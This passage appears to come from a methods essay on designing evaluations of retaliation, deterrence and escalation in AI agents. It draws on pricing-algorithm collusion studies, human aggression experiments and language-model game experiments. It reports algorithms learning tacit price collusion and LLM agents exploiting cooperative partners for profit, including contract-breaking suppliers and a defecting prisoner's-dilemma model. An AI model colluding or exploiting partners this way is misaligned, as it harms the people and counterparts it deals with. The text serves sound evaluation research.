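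The price cut before the return may still have been a punishment. In a market with only two prices, high and low, a firm using a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift charges the high price if both firms chose the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. If both firms use this strategy and one undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Every starting point leads to the same high prices, yet den Boer and colleagues count this as a genuine collusive equilibrium when firms are patient enough. The most successful Q-learners in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learned this strategy. Calvano and colleagues reported that prices returned from every starting point in 92% of their sessions, and saw this as a sign that cooperation was robust.

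The price collapse described earlier, when frozen algorithms were paired with ones they had not trained with, is stronger evidence. Prices fell just as far when both algorithms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the cause was a lack of responses that would have brought them back to a shared high price, rather than a difference in the prices they were used to. Calvano and colleagues had already seen a similar collapse, with the profit gain falling from 85% to about 20% of the possible maximum.

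The failure of a single undercut to raise profits also shows little about whether better plans would fail. The forced undercut, after which the algorithm returned to its old policy, was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. On average the algorithm gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the best possible plan against each partner's frozen table, including plans that deviate repeatedly, and it raised profits by an average of 17.5%. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already earning as much as they could.

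A lookup table can hold a working punishment rule. The researchers wrote two such rules by hand in that format, one that punished for as long as the rival undercut and one that punished permanently, and both worked. They conclude that the learned prices stayed high because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they found the profitable deviations. In five more pairs, trained until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

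This is good evidence against the idea that each algorithm carries with it a punishment rule that makes every deviation unprofitable. It is weaker evidence against punishment of any kind, since the rival's price cut hurts the firm that deviated, at least when the two have trained together. The evidence also comes from algorithms that use simple tables in one simulated market. Frick's algorithms, which use neural networks, made the tested price cut unprofitable in 36% of cases. About a fifth of the simulations where the cut was profitable still showed a punishment pattern, but the punishment was too weak to deter the cut. An agent can therefore retaliate without making an attack on it unprofitable.

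### From prices to attacks

The most useful lesson for tests of aggression is to pair each provocation with a harmless event of the same size. Economists can compare a price cut with an equal price increase. A shot has no natural opposite, so the evaluator has to design a harmless sham event and check that agents notice it.

The result also means something different in a test of aggression. An economist would treat an algorithm that responds in the same way to price cuts and price rises as doubtful evidence of collusion, but an agent that shoots a neighbour after a harmless surprise has made a first strike. The argument about trigger rules doesn't change this, because an agent that punishes any departure from a familiar pattern will harm strangers who have never learned it.

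In most of the pricing experiments, the firm that made the forced cut then went back to its own learned policy. Calvano and colleagues noticed that after a small forced cut, the firm lowered its price again as soon as it regained control, as if taking part in its own punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn to punish themselves for deviating, through schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions at all. The firm that deviated may therefore be partly responsible for a period of low prices. A co-player that returns to a peaceful script avoids this problem, because only the focal agent can cause any harm that follows.

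It also matters which agent the evaluator forces to attack. Den Boer and colleagues give an example with two prices in which firms A and B both charge the high price unless A undercut B in the previous period, in which case both charge the low one. If the experimenter forces A to undercut, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But if B undercuts, A does nothing, so B could keep undercutting it for ever. By the definitions used for attacks, only B retaliates. An evaluator testing two trained agents together therefore needs to force an attack from each side.

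The size of the provocation can matter too. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms responded in much the same way to small and large price cuts. But in one run that Frick examines closely, prices gradually returned to high levels after small deviations and settled near the competitive level after large ones. An agent that ignores a single hit may still respond to losing everything it owns, so the evaluator should test at least one mild and one severe attack.

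An evaluator can check all 225 starting points because each algorithm sees only the last two prices and always makes the same choice when it sees them again. An agent that moves around a map or remembers conversations can be in far too many states to list, so the evaluator has to sample starting states and seeds, and can miss a rare case in which the agent never returns to peace.

### A betrayal and an apology between language models

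In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) forced a single betrayal on a language-model agent and followed it with a concession. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly chose how much to produce, and the more they produced in total, the less each unit earned. If each agent considered only its own profit, both would produce 5 units, but both earn more if each produces 3.75. The agents started at 5 and had reached 3.75 by round 5.

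In round 6, the researchers set the opponent's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to an output of 3.75, and the agent responded with 5. In round 7, they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness after an apology, though the apology was only the cut in output.

The agent's return to 3.75 is the more informative result. Its most profitable response to an output of 2.5 would have been 6.25, so it passed up a chance to exploit the concession. The evidence for retaliation is weaker. An agent that cared only about its own profit would have responded to the betrayal by raising its output to about 4.69. This agent raised its output to 5, and the extra 0.31 or so units hurt the opponent but reduced the agent's own profit by less than half of one percent. The agent had also started at 5, so it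 may simply have returned to its opening move.

The missing controls make other explanations hard to exclude:

- **No sham.** Forcing the opponent's output down by the same amount, with no betrayal before it, would show whether the agent responds to any sudden change.
- **No betrayal without an apology.** If the opponent had simply returned to 3.75 after the betrayal, the agent might have done the same, and the concession would have made no difference.
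- **No comparison without a betrayal.** In another of the paper's examples, an agent produced 4.5 units in round 9 and output reached 5.25 in the last round because the end was near. A betrayal shortly before the end would seem to have caused that rise.

Yao and colleagues also illustrate the test with a single run, so it isn't clear how often the agent would respond this way. An agent may also retaliate because of an instruction in its prompt. Their sample prompt for cooperative play in a related bidding game, for example, includes an instruction to punish an opponent that exploits the agent. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent would do otherwise should leave that instruction out.

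*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies apologies in a more controlled way. The researchers tell language-model agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma turned out. Each agent decides whether to apologise, learns what the other decided, and then chooses its next move. Because the researchers set the outcome, they can separate the decision to apologise from the events that led to it. But each scenario stands alone, so the method measures only the next move, not how long a response lasts or whether cooperation resumes.

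An evaluator could combine the two designs by running a real repeated game with four conditions: a betrayal or a sham, each followed by an apology or by an unrelated message of the same length. The retaliation effect is the difference in harm between the two conditions without an apology. If the apology reduces harm after a betrayal but not after a sham, it has reduced retaliation. If it reduces harm equally after both, the agent is probably just responding to a friendly message.

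## When the co-player keeps attacking: separating punishment from self-defence and self-interest

Testing the focal agent against a co-player that keeps attacking shows how its response depends on the number and severity of the attacks. Repeated attacks also make the response harder to interpret, because hitting back may prevent the next attack and, in many games, also increases the agent's reward. The co-player follows a fixed script regardless of what the agent does, so the test measures how the agent responds but not whether its response would reduce the attacks.

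### Measuring a dose-response curve

In medicine, a dose-response curve plots the size of a drug's effect against the dose. Here the dose is provocation and the response is the harm the focal agent does to its attacker.

The reactive form of the Taylor task is a good model. Weidler, Habel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Aggressive Behavior*, ran three experiments, each with 27 volunteers who played 90 rounds. In the first experiment, the penalty for losing a round was between 0 and 100 cents, and the opponent's average choice rose from 20 cents in the first 30 rounds to 50 in the next 30 and 82 in the last 30. For every extra 10 cents the opponent chose, volunteers chose about 3.7 cents more in the following round. Volunteers also responded more strongly to greater provocation when the penalty was painful heat on the forearm.

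Participants saw the opponent's choice in every round but forfeited the money only if they lost. For each extra 10 cents the opponent chose, they responded with 4.2 cents after losing a round and 3.1 cents after winning one. About three quarters of the response remained when the opponent's choice had cost them nothing, so they were reacting to what the opponent had tried to do as well as to the loss.

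An evaluator should use graded levels of provocation, as this study did, but should not present them in increasing order. The opponent became harsher from one run to the next, so by the last run participants faced both stronger provocation and a longer history of it. Weidler and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the two. With a trained agent, the evaluator can test each level in separate episodes and clear the agent's memory between them.

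The number of attacks and their severity should also vary separately. The study protocol *Moderating and mediating mechanisms of the association between endogenous testosterone and aggression* plans one ten-minute run in which an opponent takes a point 10 times and another in which it does so 20 times, with each provocation equally severe. In a grid world, the evaluator could shorten the gap between the co-player's shots in one series of tests and increase the loss from each shot in another.

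The curve's shape matters as well as its height. The retaliator in the earlier table would produce a straight line, while the grudge-holder's curve would jump after the first attack and then stay flat.

A curve that levels off may reflect the rules of the game. If a beam needs 10 steps to recharge, no agent can fire more than about 10 times in 100 steps, however often its neighbour shoots it. The evaluator should report the highest rate the game allows, and again correct for time spent out of play. A straight-line fit, which Weidler and colleagues used, cannot show a plateau, so plotting the average response at each dose is better.

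To see whether the harm spreads, the evaluator can add a third agent that never attacks and plot the harm done to it against the same doses. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a similar test on language models by scripting the disgrace of one member of an agent's group. The agents gave the offender fewer points but treated the rest of the group as before. This is encouraging, but the penalty was mild, and the agents could keep any points they didn't give away, so they gained by withholding points from the offender.

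### Why defecting against a constant defector is not punishment

The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem in a purer form. With a common set of payoffs, the focal agent gets:

| Focal agent's choice | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Against a co-player that defects in every round, the focal agent gets 0 per round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will therefore defect every time. An agent that wants to hurt the co-player will too, because defecting cuts the co-player's payoff from 5 to 1. Both agents make the same choices, so the evaluator can't count these defections as punishment. They may still be retaliation under the counterfactual definition, if the agent would have cooperated with a peaceful partner.

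A co-player that defects at random causes the same difficulty. If it defects with probability p, the focal agent's average gain from defecting is

[5(1 − p) + 1p] − [3(1 − p) + 0p] = 2 − p,

which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. Defecting is the best reply to any co-player whose later moves don't depend on what the agent does.

Public goods games have the same flaw. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses one with Qwen 2.5 models, in which each token a player puts into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of four players. A player therefore ends up 0.6 tokens better off by keeping a token than by contributing it, whatever the others do. If a player stops contributing when others free-ride, it may be punishing them or saving its tokens.

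High rates of reciprocity in language models may partly reflect ordinary profit-seeking rather than retaliation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes agents that make contracts as customers and suppliers and can then break them. The agents answered defection with defection in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. But suppliers running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also defected against a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games, and made more profit by doing so.

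### A harmful action that costs its user

The remedy is to give the agent a separate action that harms the co-player, reduces the agent's own reward and brings it no direct gain. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, participants chose after each round of a prisoner's dilemma whether to spend 1, 2 or 3 points to deduct 10, 20 or 30 from their partner. Defecting in the game could still be self-interested, but spending points on deductions brought no immediate profit.

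*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a version for language models. After contributing to a shared pot, agents in one of two institutions can punish or reward one another, and each unit costs them one token. The equally priced reward option is a useful control, because an agent that uses every available action will reward attackers as well as punish them.

The evaluator should also vary how many points the agent must give up to punish. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and language models saw someone divide 30 points with another player, and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points. Punishment that takes 0 points reveals little about motive, but an agent that gives up 9 loses almost everything it has. The participants in that task were bystanders, so to measure retaliation, the evaluator would make the focal agent the victim.

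An action that brings no immediate gain may still benefit the agent later. *When Punishment Pays* analyses repeated games in which punishment makes its target more cooperative, and finds many conditions under which the punisher regains what it gave up to punish. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* shows that an agent known to retaliate may also deter others who learn of its reputation. So if an agent accepts a loss to harm an attacker, immediate profit can't be its motive, but preventing future attacks still could be. An evaluator testing a language model can remove most of this later benefit by telling it that the round is the last and that nobody else will learn what happened.

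With a small network, the evaluator can instead check whether punishment fades when it has no effect. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built agents whose punishment fades in this way. Each agent pays to fine others, and the probability that it fines a defector is one minus the share of past periods in which fining failed to reduce that defector's offences. In a public goods game and a stag hunt, the agents at first punished constant defectors and random players often, spared constant cooperators, and punished less once they found that punishment wasn't working.

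The fines in the public goods game also fell as contributions rose. Agents that contributed nothing received the full fine, those that contributed 0.1 received 79% of it, those that contributed 0.2 received 70%, and full contributors received none. Tang and colleagues wrote the rules for how often and how heavily to punish, and the agents learned only which actions harmed them. The results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces measured punishment, but they show what such punishment looks like. The researchers also tested a version that always punished defections, and it kept fining constant defectors even though the fines had no effect. Because this version placed no value on hurting others, persistence alone doesn't prove that an agent values the harm.

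In games that have no separate punishing action but let agents choose how much harm to do, the evaluator can measure how much more harm an agent does than its most profitable reply would. For example, the agent that answered a betrayal produced slightly more than the most profitable amount. Yao and colleagues explain its choice with a formula in which one number sets how strongly the agent punishes inequality, and they calculate that the number was 1. But they derived it from a single choice, which a formula with an adjustable number can easily fit. The evaluator could test the formula by exposing the agent to betrayals of several sizes and checking whether the same number predicts its other replies.

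### Disarming the attacker or offering a way out

An agent may also give up reward to hit an attacker because the hit stops the next attack. To separate self-defence from punishment, the evaluator lets the attacks begin and then removes the need for defence. The attacker can lose its weapon in view of the focal agent, leave for a place where the focal agent could follow by giving up some reward, or stay armed while the focal agent gets a safe exit.

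| Motive for hitting back | Attacker disarmed | Attacker leaves | Agent has an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Stops | Stops | Leaves |
| Self-interest, such as getting the attacker's apples | Continues while it pays | Stops if the apples are now free | Stays if fighting pays more |
| Punishment | May continue | May pursue | May stay to hit back |

The punishment row is uncertain because an agent that punishes only to prevent future attacks has no reason to hit an attacker that is permanently disarmed. If the harm stops once the attacker is disarmed, it depended on the threat, but the agent may have been either blocking the next shot or punishing the attacker to deter later ones. If the harm continues even though the agent loses reward and gains nothing by it, self-defence is a poor explanation, provided the agent could tell that the attacker had no weapon.

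Punishment and self-defence are easily mixed in the Point Subtraction Aggression Paradigm, a common laboratory test. In the version described in *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression*, participants earn a point by pressing one key 100 times, and a fictitious opponent sometimes steals points. Pressing a second key 10 times takes a point from the opponent without adding it to the participant's total. Pressing a third key 10 times protects the participant's points. Either of these last two choices prevents theft for 250 seconds.

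Taking a point brings no direct gain, but it protects the participant as well as the protective button does, for the same effort. Someone who wants only safety has no reason to prefer one button to the other, so the total number of points taken, the usual measure of aggression, can include self-defence. A better sign of punishment is how much more often participants take points than protect their own. *Anger and aggression in borderline personality disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* notes that some versions have only two buttons. Without a protective button, this comparison is impossible. In a test of artificial agents, only the protective action should stop the attacks.

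### The Fight-or-Escape experiment

Most laboratory tests of aggression let participants choose how hard to hit back but not whether to fight. *Hit or Run* (Beyer, Buades-Rotger and colleagues, 2017) changed the Taylor task so that participants could also avoid the fight. Volunteers played reaction-time rounds against two fictitious opponents. The loser of each round heard an unpleasant scratching sound at a volume the winner had chosen, from 1 to 8. The mild opponent chose an average volume of 2.3, and the harsh one 6.0.

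Each participant met each opponent 20 times. Before a round, the participant could put on a ring and become invisible, up to ten times in all. If they did, nobody scored a point or heard the sound in that round. The score had no effect on pay, so participants who escaped gave up only a chance to win the round.

| | First experiment, 27 women | Second experiment, 34 people |
|---|---|---|
| Order of opponents | Random | Alternating |
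| Average volume chosen for harsh opponent | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Average volume chosen for mild opponent | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Escapes from harsh opponent | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Escapes from mild opponent | 2.5 | 1.8 |

In the first experiment, participants clearly punished the harsh opponent more than the mild one, but the difference in escapes could easily have been due to chance. Escaping could lead straight to another round with the same opponent. In the second experiment, escaping the harsh opponent always led to a round with the mild one. Participants escaped the harsh opponent significantly more often, and the difference in punishment was smaller and no longer quite significant. Evidently, escapes are a good measure of who wants to leave only if escaping brings real relief.

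A test without an exit overstates retaliation because it forces people who would rather leave to stay and choose a punishment. The lowest volume in this task was 1, so every participant had to register some aggression in each round they played. In the first experiment, participants faced the harsh opponent in about 16.7 of 20 rounds and chose an average volume of 4.0, for a total of about 67. If they had been unable to leave and had chosen the same volume in the other rounds, the total would have been 80, about a fifth more. This is only an illustration, because Beyer and colleagues had no group without an exit.

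They also point out that an average volume cannot distinguish someone who fights every round from someone who escapes half of them and punishes equally hard in the rest. An evaluator should therefore report how often the agent escapes, how much harm it does when it stays, and the total harm.

Evidence from outside the laboratory task also links being able to leave a partner with less punishment. Arai et al. (2022) studied 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Those who thought others in their society had many chances to find new partners punished less. This was a correlation, however, and the experiment's own cue about changing partners mattered less than participants' view of their society, although they noticed the cue.

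Chen let language-model agents whose own group had turned on them give up 3 of 10 points to change teams. If an agent loses more points by leaving than by hitting back, it may fight just to save points, so both options should take away the same number. The evaluator should also check that the agent knows how to leave, for example by seeing whether it uses the exit to get away from a fire.

### A worked case: "troublemaking" and "retaliation"

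*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) measured both unprovoked and provoked defection in a language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407. The model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted co-players that always cooperated, always defected, or defected at random with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In each round, two cooperators served 1 year in prison each and two defectors served 3 each. If only one player defected, the defector went free and the cooperator served 5.

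| Measure | What it counts | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking rate | Defections after the co-player cooperated | Always cooperates |
| Exploitability rate | Cooperation while the co-player defects | Always defects |
| Retaliatory rate | Defections in response to a defection | Random |
| Forgiveness rate | Cooperation after the co-player defects and then cooperates | Random |

The model's median retaliatory rate was 1.00, and its median forgiveness and exploitability rates were zero. Ong and colleagues then steered it towards agreeableness by adding a pattern associated with that trait to its internal activity. The median retaliatory rate fell to 0.25, while forgiveness rose to 0.75 and exploitability to 0.44. The median troublemaking rate was zero after steering. They conclude that steering a model towards cooperation can make it easier to exploit.

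The retaliatory rate, like the similar measure described earlier, is 1.00 for any model that always defects. Defecting was also the best reply to the random player, saving the model an average of 1.3, 1.5 or 1.7 years per round, depending on how often that player defected.

The median forgiveness rate was zero, which supplies part of the missing comparison. In a typical game, the unsteered model also defected whenever the random player returned to cooperation. It may have defected throughout the game, or it may have started after the random player's first defection and never stopped. Its moves before that first defection would help to show which.

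The steered model defected 25% of the time both after a defection and after a return to cooperation, so the fall in "retaliation" looks like a general rise in cooperation. These are medians of separate measures, so individual games may differ. The steered model defected in about 56% of rounds against the constant defector, which is one hint that it responded to the amount of provocation, but defecting also saved it more there, 2 years per round.

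The troublemaking rate is a better measure, because every defection against a constant cooperator is a first strike. The name suggests malice, but self-interest or fear could also explain the defections, since the model saved a year each time it defected. In a sample of its reasoning, the unsteered model noted that both prisoners had cooperated in the first round, but chose to defect to shorten its own sentence, assuming the worst case that the other always defects. The measure also leaves out the opening round, when there is no previous move to count.

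A better version would let the model serve an extra month to add a year to its co-player's sentence. The evaluator would compare how often the model did this after the co-player defected and after the co-player cooperated, with and without the option of leaving the game for a fixed sentence.

### Learned reciprocity in spatial games

Researchers had earlier trained agents to reciprocate in grid worlds. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted an equivalent of tit for tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, for games in which cooperating takes many steps. They trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside imitators that received an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator:

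extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

Niceness measures how an agent's recent actions affect the other's future reward. In one variant, the researchers wrote a formula for it in each game, and in the other, the imitator learned to estimate it. In Coins, one of the games, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The learned estimate averaged −0.35 when an agent took the other's coin and about zero when it took its own. Pairs with an imitator earned more in total than two selfish agents and left more of each other's coins alone.

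Coins has the same confound as the prisoner's dilemma, because taking the other player's coin always earns a point. A theft that follows a theft is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. Eccles and colleagues have better evidence because they chose the imitator's reward and know that the imitator loses reward by being less nice than its partner.

That makes imitators useful for checking a test of retaliation. An evaluator can train one imitator and one purely selfish agent, then see whether the test can distinguish them. Trying both kinds of imitator would also show whether the test can detect weaker reciprocity. In a river-cleaning game, Eccles and colleagues measured how strongly each agent influenced the others. Innovators' influence on imitators was 0.97 when the imitators used the hand-written formula, but only 0.35 when they learned what counts as nice, not far above the 0.27 between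 selfish agents.

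## Testing whether retaliation deters or escalates

To test whether retaliation deters or escalates attacks, the evaluator needs co-players whose later behaviour depends on how the focal agent responds. A co-player with a fixed script attacks just as often whether or not the focal agent hits back.

### Partners that reform when punished

Melting Pot already includes some co-players that change their behaviour when punished. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, one partner defects until the focal agent punishes it by defecting, then switches to tit for tat. A noisy version does the same, but after switching it sometimes defects when tit for tat calls for cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues call such partners "corrigible", meaning that punishment can persuade them to cooperate. They recommend punishing the partner first, cooperating once it cooperates consistently, and being more generous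 towards the noisy version.

In this game, an agent can reform its partner just by playing selfishly. An agent that always defects will trigger its partner's switch from defecting to copying, but it will then keep defecting, and its partner will do the same. The evaluator should therefore check both that the partner reforms and that the focal agent then stops punishing it.

The suite's Chicken game has the same two partners, and there punishing a partner lowers the focal agent's own payoff. Against a partner that plays hawk, the agent gets 2 by playing dove and 0 by playing hawk. A count of hawk moves can mislead in this game, because two players who always play dove get 3 each, while two who take turns playing hawk average 3.5. By that count, an agent that alternates with its reformed partner, as Agapiou and colleagues recommend, would seem to be in a permanent fight.

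The test needs two co-players for contrast. The first keeps attacking whatever the focal agent does, and the suite's constant defector can fill this role. The second responds to retaliation by attacking more, and the evaluator would have to write it. In a game with beams, it could fire two extra shots for every shot it receives. In a game with only two choices, it can't defect harder, but it can defect for two extra rounds each time the focal agent retaliates. Melting Pot's partners that defect permanently after one defection are similar, but they start out peaceful, so the focal agent has no attacks to deter.

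### Comparing the agent with a version that never retaliates

The evaluator runs each co-player against the focal agent's real policy and against a copy that never retaliates. Whenever the copy is about to harm the co-player, the evaluator substitutes the harmless action that the policy rates highest. The deterrent effect is the difference in the co-player's later attacks:

deterrent effect = E[A | never retaliates] − E[A | real policy]

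Here A is the number of attacks the co-player makes after the focal agent's first chance to respond. A positive result means retaliation reduced these attacks, and a negative one means it increased them. In the hypothetical results below, the focal agent returns one attack for each attack it receives, and all figures are attacks per 100 steps.

| Co-player | Its attacks on the copy that never retaliates | Its attacks on the real agent | Attacks by both sides with the real agent |
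|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms when punished | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Reforms, but sometimes attacks by accident | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Never reforms | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Hits back harder | 10 | 17 | 34 |

The deterrent effects are 8, 6, 0 and −7. Their average, 1.75, would make this agent look like a weak deterrent, although it strongly deters two of the co-players and makes a third much more violent.

The co-player's attacks can also fall because it is out of the game. Counting attacks per step in play corrects for the lost time, but a co-player that returns to a distant starting point may still take time to find its victim. A better control is to remove the co-player for the same length of time without an attack by the focal agent. Retaliation deters only if attacks fall further after it than they do in this control. In Territory, where a second hit removes a player permanently, the test has to rely on what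 the co-player does after the first hit.

Scripted co-players can respond to retaliation but can't anticipate it. To test whether the prospect of retaliation prevents attacks, the evaluator can train one new attacker against the frozen focal agent and another against the copy that never retaliates, then compare how often each attacks at the end of training. This takes much more computation than using scripted co-players, but a trained attacker may find ways to attack that the programmer of a script might miss.

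### When an attack stops paying

An evaluator can also calculate whether attacking the focal agent benefits the attacker. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, made the equivalent calculation for trading agents. Two agents each had 100 units of the same asset and had to sell them all within ten periods. Every sale lowered the price for both. Selling at an even pace is best for the pair, but each agent can gain by departing from a shared slow pace. This departure corresponds to an attack.

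The researchers trained ten pairs for 40,000 episodes each. In every pair, both agents ended with lower selling costs than in the competitive equilibrium. To find a deviation worth deterring, the researchers then trained new agents against a seller that followed the pairs' average schedule whatever happened. The new agents found a schedule that beat the shared one. The researchers then froze the original pairs, forced one agent to make the first trade of the new schedule, and let it return to its own policy.

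They compared the deviator's total cost in three cases:

- **C_B**, its cost with no deviation;
- **C_0**, its cost when it deviates and the other agent carries on as if nothing had happened;
- **C_R**, its cost when it deviates and the other agent responds as it has learned to.

Retaliation deters the deviation if C_0 is below C_B and C_R is above C_B. The first condition means that an unanswered deviation pays off, so there is something to deter. The second means that retaliation leaves the deviator worse off than if it had stayed peaceful. The same test works for attacks, with the inequalities reversed because rewards replace costs. Suppose a co-player collects 30 apples if it stays peaceful and 36 if it attacks and the focal agent does nothing. If it collects 33 when the focal agent retaliates, the retaliation has halved the gain from attacking, but a self-interested co-player would still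 attack, because its total has to fall below 30 for retaliation to deter it.

The trading agents passed this test. After a deviation, the other agent sold more in periods 2 to 5 than it otherwise would have, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. In all ten pairs, the deviator lost more from this than it had gained by deviating, whichever agent deviated. The punishing agent did about as well as if it had ignored the deviation, but it passed up similar schedules that would have earned it more and hurt the deviator less.

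Both conditions held in all 10,000 test cases, but the 500 episodes for each pair were almost identical, so the sample is effectively ten pairs with two roles each. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only one deviation, in the first trade, after which the deviator went back to its usual policy. A deviator with a better plan for the remaining trades might still have profited, as the best plans did in the pricing audit described earlier. The price also had almost no random movement, so an unexpected price could only mean that the other agent had changed its sales. In a noisier market, the agents might miss deviations or punish ones that never happened.

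### How patient the attacker has to be

Retaliation comes after the attack, so it deters only a co-player that gives enough weight to future payoffs. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the co-player gives to its payoff in the next round relative to this one. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. We can calculate how large δ must be using the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

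Suppose first that the focal agent cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects permanently. Peace gives the co-player 3 in every round, for a total value of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting gives it 5 once and 1 in every later round. Peace is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

Tit for tat is easier to exploit. The co-player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the focal agent retaliates, and then return to peace. It gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. The raid doesn't pay when

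3 + 3δ ≥ 5 + 0δ,

so δ must be at least 2/3. Defecting in every round against tit for tat gives the same payoffs as against permanent retaliation, so a δ of 1/2 is enough to rule that out. A co-player with a δ between 1/2 and 2/3 would therefore find raids on a tit-for-tat agent profitable but a permanent war unprofitable.

If δ is the chance of another round, these thresholds correspond to games that last two and three rounds on average, so most repeated games are long enough. The discounting a co-player was trained with can matter more, because learning algorithms usually discount future reward at every time step, and many steps may pass between encounters. In Melting Pot's repeated matrix games, Agapiou and colleagues expect trained players to interact more than 50 times in an episode of at least 1,000 steps, or roughly once every 20 steps. A co-player with a discount factor of 0.99 per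 step gives the next encounter a weight of about 0.82, so tit for tat can deter it. With a discount factor of 0.97, the weight is about 0.54, and only harsher retaliation can deter the co-player. Evaluators who train attackers for this test should report the discount factor, because the same focal agent could deter one attacker and fail to deter another that differs only in how it discounts.

### Reply ratios

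The thresholds show when retaliation prevents an attack. If an attack happens anyway and both sides retaliate, the amount of fighting depends on how much harm each side returns. Let g1 be the harm the focal agent does in reply to each unit of harm it receives, and g2 the same for the co-player. If the co-player starts with one unit of harm, the focal agent returns g1, the co-player answers with g1·g2, and so on. Each pair of replies multiplies the harm by g1·g2. The exchange dies out if this product is below 1, continues at the same level if it equals 1, and grows if it is above 1, until something such as the recharging time of a weapon stops it. When the product is below 1, the total harm is

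(1 + g1)/(1 − g1·g2).

Suppose the co-player attacks first, doing one unit of harm. The focal agent then returns 1.2 times the harm it receives, and the co-player returns 0.7 times. The product is 0.84, so the exchange dies out, but the harm takes about four pairs of replies to fall by half. The total harm is 2.2/0.16, or 13.75 units, with 6.25 from the co-player and 7.5 from the focal agent. If the focal agent had ignored the first attack, the total would have been one unit. Retaliation can therefore escalate a fight that eventually fades, because the replies make it last longer. If the focal agent had returned only half the harm it received, the total would have been about 2.3 units.

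An agent's own ratio doesn't show whether it escalates, because the outcome depends on the product of the two agents' ratios. An agent that returns 0.9 times the harm it receives seems restrained, but its fights grow without limit against a co-player with a ratio of 1.2. If the co-player's ratio is 0.7, they die out after about five units of harm in total.

The evaluator can estimate g1 from single attacks of known severity by dividing the retaliation effect by the harm the attack did. The evaluator can then use g1 to predict the total harm in a longer exchange and compare the prediction with the actual total. If the actual total is much larger, the agent may be responding to all the earlier attacks together instead of only the latest one.

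### When equal replies aren't equal

People can escalate a conflict even when they are trying to return exactly what they received. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers. They told each person to match the force the other had just used, and neither knew the other's instructions. A motor made the first press, at 0.25 newtons. The force rose by an average of 38% on each turn, and after eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons. This gives a reply ratio of 1.38 for each side, and the product of the two ratios is about 1.9.

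Both people in such an exchange may sincerely believe that the other pressed harder. In a second experiment, 12 volunteers tried to reproduce a force on their own finger. They used too much force when they pressed directly with their other hand, but were much more accurate when they controlled a motor with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues concluded that people feel a force about half as strongly when they produce it themselves.

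Many artificial agents get more information about the harm they receive than about the harm they cause. A small network trained on its own reward learns how an attack affects that reward, but may receive no information about how its attacks harm others. With language-model agents, an evaluator could test for escalation by telling two copies to return exactly the harm they received and checking the log to see whether the harm rises.

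Later work suggests that a single ratio may not describe a whole exchange. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, tested forces of up to 10 newtons. People working alone with a robot returned forces below about 2 newtons too strongly and forces above that too weakly. When 16 pairs exchanged forces with a curtain between them, small forces grew and large ones shrank until they settled near the level where people return what they receive. The exchanges in the earlier experiment began at 0.25 newtons, well inside the range where people return too much. An evaluator should therefore measure reply ratios for mild and severe attacks separately. An agent with a ratio of 1.4 for mild attacks and 0.8 for severe ones will escalate a mild conflict to a moderate one, but not without limit.

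Takagi and colleagues also tested 15 pairs who sat face to face. In 11 of those pairs, both people returned much less force than they received, and the force quickly faded. The physical task was the same with and without the curtain, so perception alone can't explain the difference.

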